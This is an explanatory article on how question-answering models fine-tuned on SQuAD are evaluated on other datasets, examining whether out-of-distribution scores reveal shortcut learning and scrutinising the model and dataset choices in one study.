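# Out-of-distribution evaluation of SQuAD-trained question-answering models: when the choice of test datasets ranks models worse than in-domain testing

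## What a SQuAD model does, and why it is tested on other datasets

In extractive question answering, a system answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. It takes the passage and question as input and returns the positions of the answer's first and last words, without writing any text of its own. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022), a course handout, compares the task to using a highlighter.

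The best-known dataset for the task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented in *SQuAD*. Nearly a decade later it was still the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Anyone who wants to use one of those models has to choose among them, and researchers often advise choosing by the scores the models reach on datasets other than SQuAD. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested that advice in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*

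### A passage, a question and a score

One SQuAD passage about the weather begins by explaining that precipitation is condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". One of the questions on it is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To answer this, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. A later sentence describes droplets that merge when they hit "other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". Another question asks where droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

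Crowdworkers wrote up to five of these questions for each paragraph, with the text in front of them, and highlighted the shortest stretch of it that answered each question. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the text. The crowdworkers produced 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The researchers then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a development set and 10% to a test set that they kept secret. Most published comparisons therefore use the development set, also known as the validation set.

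Two scores are in common use. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer after light normalisation. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, puts both strings into lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that the prediction contains, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the reference is "within a cloud", which normalises to the two words "within cloud":

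| Prediction | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a cloud. | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| cloud | 0 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud | 0 | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 |
| gravity | 0 | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0.00 |

Where a question has several reference answers, the script takes the best score over all of them, and the final figure is the average over questions. Exact match gives no credit for "cloud", though most readers would accept it. On the original test set, human answers reached 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% exact match, mostly because annotators disagreed about inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match therefore measures both whether a model found the answer and whether it started and ended the answer where the annotators would have.

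Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that a model therefore only has to "select the span that seems most related to the question", and never has to check that the text supports it. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A model scores 1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives any span. One strong system of the time reached 85.8% F1 when trained and tested on version 1.1, and 66.3% on version 2.0. Humans scored 91.2% on version 1.1 and 89.5% on version 2.0.

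### How a model learns the task

Researchers usually build such a model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. The pretrained model is a network that has already learned a lot about word use from plain text, and fine-tuning continues its training on examples of the task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) popularised this method with *BERT*. They pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, training it to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces from the text on both sides.

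For SQuAD they joined the question and the passage into one sequence. The network turns each word i of that sequence into a list of numbers, a vector T_i, which depends on all the other words, so the vector for "gravity" already reflects the question. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

P(start = i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j),

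where the sum runs over the words of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the end, and the model returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it starts. Training adjusts the two new vectors and all the old parameters together, so that the crowdworker's span becomes more probable. Devlin and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud processors to reach 91.0% F1 on the development set, which helps to explain why there are so many SQuAD models to choose from.

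This procedure does not specify how the model should find the span, so the model can lower its training error by using any property of the text that helps it locate the start and end, whether or not a careful reader would rely on that property.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a passage reads "Edith Marlowe designed the Harrow Bridge. The mayor, Tobias Finch, opened it in 1911," and the question is "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" A model could answer by understanding what designing is, or by finding the question's main words in the passage and returning the nearest person's name. Both methods give Edith Marlowe, and if most SQuAD questions are like this one, the second method will usually be right. If the passage instead read "Edith Marlowe drew the plans, and in 1911 Tobias Finch opened the Harrow Bridge," the correct answer would be the same, but the second method would give Tobias Finch, because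 his name is now closer to "Harrow Bridge."

Distance to the question's words is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer well in the training data but does not define the task. Many papers call this a "spurious feature."

Real SQuAD models have made similar mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) gave a leading model a passage about the Super Bowl and asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway. When they added a sentence at the end of the passage about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, sentences of this kind cut average F1 from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human readers lost 13.1 points on the same test, but Jia and Liang attributed much of that drop to ordinary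 slips, because the test counted only the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence per passage, humans lost only 3.4 points. The experiment does not isolate the effect of distance, since the added sentence also shares wording with the question and offers a name of the right type. But it shows that the models had been getting good average scores from cues that stop working when a distractor is present.

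Why training favours such cues is less settled. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) offered one explanation in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* They built two synthetic datasets in which they knew whether a shortcut would solve each question. Models tended to learn the shortcut questions earlier than the challenging ones, and a high share of shortcut questions in training hindered them from learning more sophisticated reasoning later.

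### In-domain and out-of-distribution tests

An in-domain (ID) test scores a model on held-out examples from its own training dataset, in this case the SQuAD validation set. The articles are new to the model, but they also come from Wikipedia, and the same kind of crowdworkers wrote the questions under the same instructions. If the nearest name is usually the answer in the training articles, it will usually be the answer in the validation articles too, and a model that picks the nearest name will score well on both.

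Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the training pictures equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. Testing it on more pictures of the same sort could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

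An out-of-distribution (OOD) test does something similar with existing data, by scoring the model on a dataset for the same task that other people collected in another way or from other sources. NewsQA is a typical choice for SQuAD models. *NewsQA* (2016) names SQuAD as the dataset most closely related to its own, because in both the answer is a span of the text and there is no list of candidates. But NewsQA's question writers saw only a summary of the news article, whereas SQuAD's writers saw the paragraph that contained the answer. This difference probably changes how much a question's wording overlaps with the wording around its answer, and shortcuts rely on that kind of regularity.

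### The inference from a good score to sound reading

Many researchers therefore infer that a model that scores well on other datasets must rely less on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues find that much work on question answering relies on this inference, and note that researchers often use "OOD performance" and "generalisation" interchangeably.

The inference is attractive partly because the datasets already exist, so a test takes little more than running the model. A new dataset can also reveal shortcuts that no one has thought of, whereas a direct measurement has to start from a suspected shortcut, such as relying on distance. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, which exposed the problem. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal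 token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

In one sense, the inference is true by definition. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that pass in-domain tests and fail out-of-distribution ones, while the intended solution passes both. But their definition concerns out-of-distribution data in general, and an actual evaluation uses one dataset, or perhaps five. A dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on it. In the toy example, a network that counts white pixels would fail on pictures with randomised sizes, but a network that goes by position would be unaffected.

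Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Think Twice* why a good score on a second dataset doesn't prove that a model has learned a sound feature. A feature that is sound for the task must agree with the examples in both the training dataset and the second one, but a feature that agrees with both can still be spurious. One valid example that contradicts it is enough to make it so, and that example may be in neither dataset. The second Harrow Bridge passage is such an example for the distance rule. If the people who built the second dataset also tended to write questions whose answers are close to the question's words, a model that uses the distance rule will still score well on it. Mikula and colleagues conclude that a model that relies on a shortcut that works on both datasets can even score higher on the second than a sounder model does.

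A low score on a new dataset is also weak evidence that a model relies on shortcuts, because the model can lose points for other reasons, such as unfamiliar formatting or annotators who mark longer answers. Results on different OOD datasets may not agree either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of large language models, argues that there is no a priori reason to expect success under one kind of shift to carry over to another. After controlling for in-domain performance, it found no clear trend in whether results on different OOD datasets agreed. It also notes that most work uses a single OOD test set per task.

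The inference may still hold in practice, because shared shortcuts might be rare or too weak to change which model ranks first. Štefánik and colleagues found that some OOD datasets ranked SQuAD models in much the same order as a direct measure of shortcut reliance did. But the rankings from two others, NaturalQuestions and SearchQA, matched that measure far less well than the ranking by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set did.

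Their procedure had four steps:

1. They chose popular models trained on SQuAD, trained several more themselves, and collected OOD datasets that earlier studies had used.
2. They scored every model by exact match on the SQuAD validation set and on each of the other datasets.
3. They measured each model's reliance on known shortcuts, by splitting the SQuAD validation set according to whether a shortcut applies and comparing the model's accuracy on the two parts.
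4. They ranked the models by each OOD score and by shortcut reliance, and computed how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, a number that runs from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The third step sets the standard for the whole comparison, and it covers only shortcuts that researchers had already identified. An OOD dataset that penalised an undiscovered shortcut would get no credit for it.

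## Choosing the models and the test datasets

An evaluator who ranks question-answering models by their scores on other datasets must first choose the models and the datasets, and these choices can change the result. Models with similar names may have been trained on different versions of SQuAD, and similarly named datasets may pose quite different tasks. Both problems occur in the lists of models and datasets that Štefánik and colleagues published with their results.

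### Ten models

In April 2025 the researchers picked five of the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face. They wanted models that people use, with some variety, and required each one to have learned the task from SQuAD only. Together the five had more than 2.4 million downloads a month. Four come from deepset, the company that makes the open-source framework Haystack, and the fifth comes from a Hugging Face user called ahotrod. The researchers then trained five more models themselves, so that at least half of the comparison would follow a single procedure.

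| Label in the paper | Pretrained network | Who fine-tuned it | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | ELECTRA large | ahotrod | SQuAD 2.0 |
| DeBERTa3-L | DeBERTa v3 large | deepset | SQuAD 2.0 |
| XLM-R-L | XLM-RoBERTa large | deepset | SQuAD 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-B | RoBERTa base | deepset | SQuAD 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | XLM-RoBERTa base, going by the link | deepset | SQuAD 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-L | RoBERTa large | the researchers | SQuAD 1.1 |
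| RoBERTa-B (ours) | RoBERTa base | the researchers | SQuAD 1.1 |
| ELECTRA-B | ELECTRA base | the researchers | SQuAD 1.1 |
| BERT-B | BERT base | the researchers | SQuAD 1.1 |
| T5-L | T5 large | the researchers | SQuAD 1.1 |

RoBERTa is essentially BERT with longer pretraining on more text, and XLM-RoBERTa is its multilingual counterpart. ELECTRA and DeBERTa are later networks of the same general type. T5 differs in that it normally writes its answer as text instead of marking a span, although it can also be given a span-marking layer like BERT's. The paper does not specify which kind of T5 model the researchers trained. This may matter, because *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found that models fine-tuned to write answers did better on other datasets, relative to their SQuAD scores, than models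 fine-tuned to mark spans.

Štefánik and colleagues searched for good settings for their own models within each family, trying seven learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and four batch sizes from 8 to 64 examples. The main text describes these settings as fixed across families, while the appendix describes the search, so presumably every family went through the same search but the chosen values could differ. Every 2,000 updates, they computed the model's loss on the SQuAD validation set, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct start and end of the answer. Training stopped after five of these checks without improvement, or after five passes through the data. SQuAD 1.1 has about 87,000 training questions, so with batches of 64 the five passes take roughly 6,800 updates, which allows only three checks, too few to trigger early stopping. With batches of 8 there would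 be about 27 checks.

Stopping training based on SQuAD validation loss selects the checkpoint that does best on SQuAD, which may not be the one that does best on other datasets. The researchers also use this validation set to compute the in-domain score and measure shortcut reliance. Their own models therefore have an advantage on it, but probably a small one, because each was chosen from a limited number of checkpoints using more than 10,000 questions.

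### Five models that also learned to abstain

All five downloaded models have "squad2" in their names, and their model cards (their descriptions on Hugging Face) confirm that they were trained on SQuAD 2.0. One card, *ELECTRA_large_discriminator language model fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0*, includes the full training command, which loads the version 2.0 files and turns on the option for unanswerable questions. The paper, however, links to version 1.1 of SQuAD. The ten models therefore meet the requirement of SQuAD training only in a loose sense, since five of them were also trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions.

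This difference could affect scores in two ways. A model that has learned to abstain may do so on a question that has an answer, and score zero. The extra questions may also change how the model reads. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant pretrained to predict spans, once on each version of SQuAD. They tested every model on answerable questions, with and without an added distractor sentence of the kind that Jia and Liang used, then repeated the test without the option to abstain. The table gives F1 without the distractor, then with it.

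| Network | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0, free to abstain | Trained on 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 / 63.8 | 78.4 / 55.2 | 88.5 / 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 / 70.5 | 84.8 / 58.0 | 91.4 / 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 / 68.6 | 85.8 / 58.9 | 91.3 / 75.8 |

When the models could abstain, training on SQuAD 2.0 lowered their scores on answerable questions by 6 to 10 points. Forcing them to answer recovered almost all of the loss, so the models had found the right span but ranked "no answer" above it. Leaving abstention on would therefore rank these models too low on any dataset where every question has an answer.

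Štefánik and colleagues almost certainly avoided this. According to the card for deepset's *roberta-base-squad2*, the model reaches 77.9% exact match on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 and 85.3% on SQuAD 1.1, where the researchers report 85.25%. The card for deepset's *deberta-v3-large-squad2* lists 84.4% and 89.2%, and the researchers report 89.25% on SQuAD 1.1. The two sets of answerable questions are not identical, but gaps of this size look very much like the one that Tran and colleagues closed by forcing an answer. The gap is larger for the multilingual model, for which deepset's *Multilingual XLM-RoBERTa large for QA on various languages* lists 72.0% on answerable questions, while the researchers report 84.7% on SQuAD 1.1.

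Forcing an answer doesn't undo what the model learned, however. With a distractor present, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than those trained on 1.1. This is a real gain in reading, because they made fewer of the mistakes that come from relying on distance to the question's words. The extra training also introduced a weakness. When Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the question's wording with "not" in front of an adjective, the SQuAD 2.0 models that were free to abstain lost almost 60 points of F1, largely because they predicted that the question had no answer. They had apparently learned to find the sentence most like the question and judge answerability from that sentence alone.

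Training on SQuAD 2.0 instead of 1.1 has an uneven effect on other datasets. When forced to answer, models trained on 2.0 averaged 53.7% F1 across five of these datasets, and models trained on 1.1 averaged 54.5%. On SearchQA, however, switching from 1.1 to 2.0 raised RoBERTa from 22.8% to 33.0% and SpanBERT from 28.1% to 29.4%, but lowered BERT from 30.4% to 28.6%. The switch reversed the models' ranking on SearchQA, which with 1.1 had been BERT, SpanBERT, RoBERTa from best to worst.

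Something similar may have happened among the ten models. Four of the five downloaded models took the top four places on SearchQA, including XLM-R-L, which came eighth on SQuAD. The two RoBERTa-base models differ by only 0.5 points on SQuAD, but on SearchQA the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 8.1 points higher. The training set can't be the whole explanation, because these two models also differ in other training settings, and DeBERTa3-L, another model trained on SQuAD 2.0, did poorly on SearchQA.

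SearchQA's passages are too long for most of these models to process at once, so the software slides a window along the passage and keeps the highest-scoring span from any window. Many windows will not contain the answer. SQuAD 1.1 gives a model very little training in assigning low scores to text without an answer, whereas SQuAD 2.0 trains models to do this. A ranking by SearchQA scores may therefore partly reflect which version of SQuAD each model was trained on.

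### The model called RoBERTa-Dist

The paper's link for "RoBERTa-Dist" leads to *xlm-roberta-base-squad2-distilled*, a multilingual model by Möller, Risch and colleagues that is based on XLM-RoBERTa, although the name suggests a distilled RoBERTa. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, its teacher. Here the teacher is deepset's large XLM-RoBERTa model, which is also among the ten models compared. If the link is correct, two of the ten are closely related, and the comparison provides somewhat less independent evidence than ten unrelated models would.

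But the link may well be wrong. On SQuAD 2.0, the distilled XLM-RoBERTa reaches 74.1% exact match and its teacher 79.5%. In the paper's SQuAD 1.1 results, "RoBERTa-Dist" reaches 86.2% and the teacher 84.7%. If the link were right, the student would trail its teacher by five points on one version and beat it by more than a point on the other. deepset has also released a distilled model based on ordinary RoBERTa. PromptLayer's *roberta-base-squad2-distilled*, a vendor's listing, gives its SQuAD 2.0 score as 80.9%, one point above deepset's plain RoBERTa-base. In the paper, "RoBERTa-Dist" is also about one point above plain RoBERTa-base, so both the label and the score fit this model much better.

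If this is a mix-up, it does not change the published scores, which come from whichever model the researchers ran. But anyone who follows the link to download that model would get a different one. Readers can catch such errors by checking a score on the model card against the corresponding score in the paper.

### One training run per model

Fine-tuning involves chance because the layer that marks the span starts from random numbers and the training examples are shuffled. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines both, produces a slightly different model. Štefánik and colleagues had only one version of each model.

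A single training run of each model is enough for someone choosing among the five downloads, because they will use the same files from Hugging Face that were tested. Broader conclusions, such as that one model family is more reliable at reading comprehension than another, or that one dataset is generally better at exposing shortcuts, require more than one run, because they should still hold when the models are retrained.

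In-domain scores usually change little between seeds, but scores on datasets designed to probe particular weaknesses can be highly unstable. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found this in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, both for reading comprehension and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The instability was present throughout training, so training for longer would not have removed it. Scores on these datasets also followed the standard validation score less closely than the researchers expected, which casts doubt on the practice of using the standard score to decide when to stop training.

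Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to correlation between the examples in a set. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of an accuracy score. Let x_i be 1 if a newly trained model gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over many training runs, the accuracy A on n questions has variance

Var(A) = (1/n²) × [Σ_i Var(x_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(x_i, x_j)].

The first sum has n terms, so after division by n² it shrinks as the test set grows. The second has n(n − 1) terms and doesn't shrink, as long as the questions stay equally correlated. If a retrained model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of its score is 1.6 percentage points. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.01, it is 5.2 points. Even chances on every question exaggerate the variation, but the comparison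 shows why a large test set doesn't guarantee a stable score.

Zhou and colleagues studied analysis sets, not ordinary datasets like SearchQA, but the same reasoning should apply wherever the questions share an unusual feature. For example, if every passage in a dataset has the same strange layout, and a training run happens to produce a model that handles that layout badly, the model will lose points on many questions at once.

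Some of the gaps between the ten models are small enough that chance could explain them. The second and third models on NewsQA are 0.05 points apart. All of the paper's NewsQA and SearchQA scores are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 2,000 test questions, so the gap is probably one question. With 2,000 questions, each NewsQA score also has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. The researchers computed confidence intervals for their shortcut measurements by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test questions. These intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, which the researchers could have measured only by training each model several times.

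### How people collected the test datasets

Each of the five out-of-distribution test datasets differs from SQuAD in several ways. The table includes SQuAD for comparison. Lengths are average numbers of tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in the versions from *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), which did not include AdversarialQA.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Did they see the passage? | Where the passage came from | Who or what located the answer | What the model reads |
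|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Yes | Wikipedia | The question writers | One paragraph, 137 tokens |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | No, only the headline and a summary | CNN articles | Other crowdworkers, who saw the full article | A news article, 599 tokens |
| TriviaQA | Authors of trivia and quiz-league questions | No | Web pages from a Bing search | A program that matched the answer string | Web text with section markers, 784 tokens |
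| SearchQA | Writers for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | No | Snippets from a Google search | A program that matched the answer string | Snippets with section markers, 749 tokens |
| NaturalQuestions | People using Google | No | A Wikipedia page | Crowdworkers | One passage from the page, 153 tokens |
| AdversarialQA | Crowdworkers trying to defeat a model | Yes | Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD | The question writers | One paragraph, as in SQuAD |

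The people who wrote the questions in NewsQA, NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and SearchQA had no passage to borrow wording from. NaturalQuestions uses questions typed into Google, while TriviaQA and SearchQA use questions by quiz authors, who often put several clues in one question. Questions average 16 tokens in TriviaQA and 17 in SearchQA, compared with 11 in SQuAD and 9 in NaturalQuestions.

SearchQA's questions also came before its text. TensorFlow's *search_qa* says that its creators started with more than 140,000 question-answer pairs from an online archive of *Jeopardy!* and then added text retrieved by Google. TriviaQA was built in a similar way. For both datasets, a program located the answers by searching the text for the answer string, a method called distant supervision. This method is inexpensive and allows a very large dataset, but nobody checked that the text around the matching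 words answers the question.

Some accepted answers in a copy of TriviaQA on Hugging Face are flawed. For the question "Which musical featured the song Flash Bang, Wallop?", the only accepted answer is "half", so a model that returns the full title, *Half a Sixpence*, scores zero for exact match. For a question about who developed the CD with Philips, the accepted answers are "sony" and "model name". For another about how Joan Molinsky is better known, they include both "joan rivers" and "joan alexandra molinsky", so a model could get full credit by finding the question's words in the passage and copying the text there.

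Errors of this kind lower every model's score, but they change the ranking only if they lower some scores more than others. The Molinsky and *Half a Sixpence* questions show how that might happen. A careful reader and a model that copies the nearest name both get credit on the Molinsky question, but the careful reader gets none on the *Half a Sixpence* question. These rows come from a copy in a converted format, not from the original release that Štefánik and colleagues link, so they illustrate the method but cannot establish how often it fails.

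### The MRQA format

Question-answering datasets come in different formats, so researchers have to convert them before running one model on several of them. Fisch and colleagues converted 18 datasets to a common format for a competition called the MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) shared task. Competitors could train on six of the datasets, including SQuAD. The organizers released some development data for another six and kept the last six secret until the final evaluation. Four of the five out-of-distribution datasets in the Štefánik study, all except AdversarialQA, are among the six training datasets. Many later researchers, including Awadalla and colleagues, have used the converted datasets to test their models.

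The format's main rules are that the answer must appear as a span in the passage and that the passage must be no longer than 800 tokens. Where a question came with several documents, the organisers joined them and cut the text off at the limit. They put one special marker before each document, another before each title, and a third between paragraphs. Where a dataset supplied only an answer string, they marked every occurrence of it. For example, the Hugging Face copy marks "mahogany" in 16 places for the question about which film had the theme "Do You Know Where You're Going To?".

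TriviaQA's passages average 784 tokens, so close to the limit that most of them must reach it. SQuAD's average 137. A model trained only on SQuAD's single paragraphs therefore meets both unfamiliar markers and passages more than five times as long. Fisch and colleagues' baseline system read up to 512 tokens at a time, including the question, and moved forward 128 tokens for each new window. The organisers trained it only on windows that contained an answer. A participating team from Apple also trained on examples without one, which gave its system the option of predicting no answer.

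A common format makes it easier to compare models on the same footing, but the conversion also changes the tasks:

- For NewsQA, the organisers dropped questions with no answer and questions on which annotators disagreed.
- For NaturalQuestions, they kept only questions with a short answer, and gave the model the passage that a crowdworker had already picked out of the Wikipedia page.
- For HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two paragraphs, they left out the distractor paragraphs that made the original difficult.

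A score on NaturalQuestions in MRQA format shows how well a model finds an answer when given the right passage, while the original dataset also tests whether the model can find that passage.

### Several datasets under one name

Versions of the same dataset can differ greatly. In the original NaturalQuestions, as TensorFlow describes it, a system has to read an entire Wikipedia page that may or may not contain the answer. The original has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 validation examples, while the MRQA version has 104,071 and 12,836.

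The paper by Štefánik and colleagues links to a version of Natural Questions for training embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match a query to a relevant passage. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions* lists 100,231 pairs, all in a single training split. Each pair consists of a query and an "answer", but the "answer" is a whole passage. In the card's example, the query is "the si unit of the electric field is", and the answer field holds a paragraph that begins with the article's title, explains what an electric field is, and mentions newtons per coulomb somewhere in the middle. The passage also contains numbered citation marks from Wikipedia. Sentence Transformers' *Natural Questions Models* describes the intended use as encoding the title and text together and comparing them with the query.

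This version has no field containing a short answer, such as "newtons per coulomb", that exact match could use as a reference. The paper doesn't explain what the researchers compared the predictions with, so another team could not reproduce the NaturalQuestions scores from the linked data alone. This matters more than it would for another dataset because NaturalQuestions is one of the two datasets whose rankings agreed least with shortcut reliance.

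Two teams that both report a "NewsQA" score may have tested their models on different questions, because more than one version of the dataset is in circulation. The original release of *NewsQA* has 119,633 examples. Microsoft's *NewsQA Dataset* page offers only the questions and answers, so users have to get the CNN stories elsewhere and combine the two, and some people have uploaded copies with this already done. The paper links to a copy of *NewsQA* that a Hugging Face user uploaded in December 2023 with two columns renamed. Its size label puts it between 10,000 and 100,000 rows, so the uploader must have removed some examples or grouped them differently.

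### AdversarialQA and adversarial SQuAD

AdversarialQA is a 2020 dataset by Max Bartolo and colleagues, though the paper credits it to Jia and Liang. It has new questions on unaltered SQuAD passages. Crowdworkers wrote each question while a trained model tried to answer it, and the dataset kept questions that the model got wrong. Jia and Liang's 2017 distractor test, often called adversarial SQuAD, instead alters the passages and keeps SQuAD's questions.

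The two tests give very different scores. deepset reports that its DeBERTa model gets 42.1% exact match on AdversarialQA and 83.5% on one form of adversarial SQuAD, while its RoBERTa-base model gets 29.5% and 78.6%. Štefánik and colleagues report 41.9% and 29.7% for the same two models, so they clearly used AdversarialQA, the Bartolo dataset. Their link also leads to that dataset, and only their citation is wrong.

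The error slightly affects the paper's argument. The researchers chose datasets that earlier work had used as out-of-distribution tests, and for AdversarialQA they cite Clark and colleagues (2019). AdversarialQA appeared in 2020, so Clark and colleagues must have used adversarial SQuAD. A reader who trusts the citation would also expect a test of resistance to distractor sentences, and so a close match with the distance shortcut. AdversarialQA may penalise that shortcut too, since a question that a shortcut answers correctly is unlikely to defeat the model, but it would do so less directly.

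Questions written to defeat a particular model also put similar models at a disadvantage. Suppose a crowdworker writes 100 questions, model A gets 50 of them right, and the dataset keeps the 50 that A got wrong. Two other models, A2 and B, would each have scored 50% on the full 100. A2 comes from the same family as A and tends to fail where A fails, so it gets 40 of A's successes right but only 10 of A's failures. B makes its mistakes independently of A and gets 25 of each right. On the published dataset, A2 therefore scores 20% and B scores 50%.

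Bartolo and colleagues reduced the problem by using three models, BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, the last an older network without such pretraining. Still, the BERT and RoBERTa families are well represented among the ten models of the Štefánik study, while T5, DeBERTa and ELECTRA had no part in the filtering. Models from those last three families took the first three places on AdversarialQA, but they did the same on TriviaQA, whose questions were written without a model, so the ranking does not clearly show a penalty for BERT and RoBERTa models. AdversarialQA has three parts, one for each model used, so an evaluator could look for the penalty by checking whether RoBERTa models do unusually badly on the part written against RoBERTa.

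### SquadShifts

AdversarialQA keeps SQuAD's passages but changes how people wrote the questions, whereas the four SquadShifts datasets apply SQuAD's method of collecting questions to new texts. John Miller and colleagues published them in 2020. Awadalla and colleagues report that the datasets contain 7,938 questions on new Wikipedia articles, 10,065 on *New York Times* articles, 9,803 on Reddit posts and 9,885 on Amazon reviews. Štefánik and colleagues did not include SquadShifts, but deepset reports scores on all four datasets for two of the ten models.

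| Exact match (F1) | RoBERTa-base | DeBERTa v3 large |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 validation set | 85.3 (91.8) | 89.2 (95.1) |
| New Wikipedia articles | 81.2 (90.6) | 83.9 (92.7) |
| *New York Times* | 82.9 (90.8) | 85.5 (93.2) |
| Reddit | 71.6 (82.9) | 73.3 (85.3) |
| Amazon reviews | 69.9 (83.3) | 73.0 (87.3) |

The new Wikipedia set is a useful starting point because neither the collection method nor the type of text has changed. Both models still lose four or five points of exact match on it, which must come from repeating the collection, for instance because different crowdworkers mark answers slightly differently. On Amazon reviews they lose another 11 points, and most of that presumably comes from the text, since the collection method is the same. The further loss in F1 is only five to seven points, so a good part of the drop in exact match comes from answers that overlap with the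 reference but begin or end in a different place.

This kind of subtraction doesn't work with NewsQA and SearchQA, because they differ from SQuAD in their text, their question writers and their way of locating answers all at once. But the SquadShifts crowdworkers could see the passage, as SQuAD's could, so all four SquadShifts sets may share SQuAD's distance shortcut and fail to reveal when a model relies on it.

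## Scoring models outside SQuAD and allowing for in-domain accuracy

Štefánik and colleagues scored all ten models by exact match on the SQuAD 1.1 validation set and on five other datasets. The last column is the plain average of each model's scores on those five.

| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | NaturalQuestions | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
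| ELECTRA-L | 89.25 | 47.90 | 37.90 | 46.85 | 35.85 | 62.18 | 46.1 |
| DeBERTa3-L | 89.25 | 47.98 | 41.93 | 45.20 | 19.05 | 54.24 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-L | 87.87 | 45.22 | 33.80 | 46.90 | 19.05 | 58.36 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 86.19 | 41.65 | 29.87 | 44.10 | 26.75 | 64.64 | 41.4 |
| T5-L | 86.11 | 46.43 | 37.93 | 47.45 | 21.35 | 67.83 | 44.2 |
| RoBERTa-B | 85.25 | 41.22 | 29.67 | 42.05 | 24.30 | 62.69 | 40.0 |
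| RoBERTa-B (ours) | 84.77 | 39.98 | 25.77 | 42.15 | 16.20 | 62.82 | 37.4 |
| XLM-R-L | 84.66 | 42.29 | 30.33 | 44.10 | 26.95 | 44.14 | 37.6 |
| ELECTRA-B | 84.17 | 38.45 | 25.27 | 40.70 | 18.50 | 60.14 | 36.6 |
| BERT-B | 81.00 | 37.32 | 20.67 | 38.15 | 19.35 | 45.88 | 32.3 |

The paper's own OOD averages are higher, such as 53.3 for ELECTRA-L, because they include the in-domain SQuAD score as a sixth dataset. The models rank in the same order either way.

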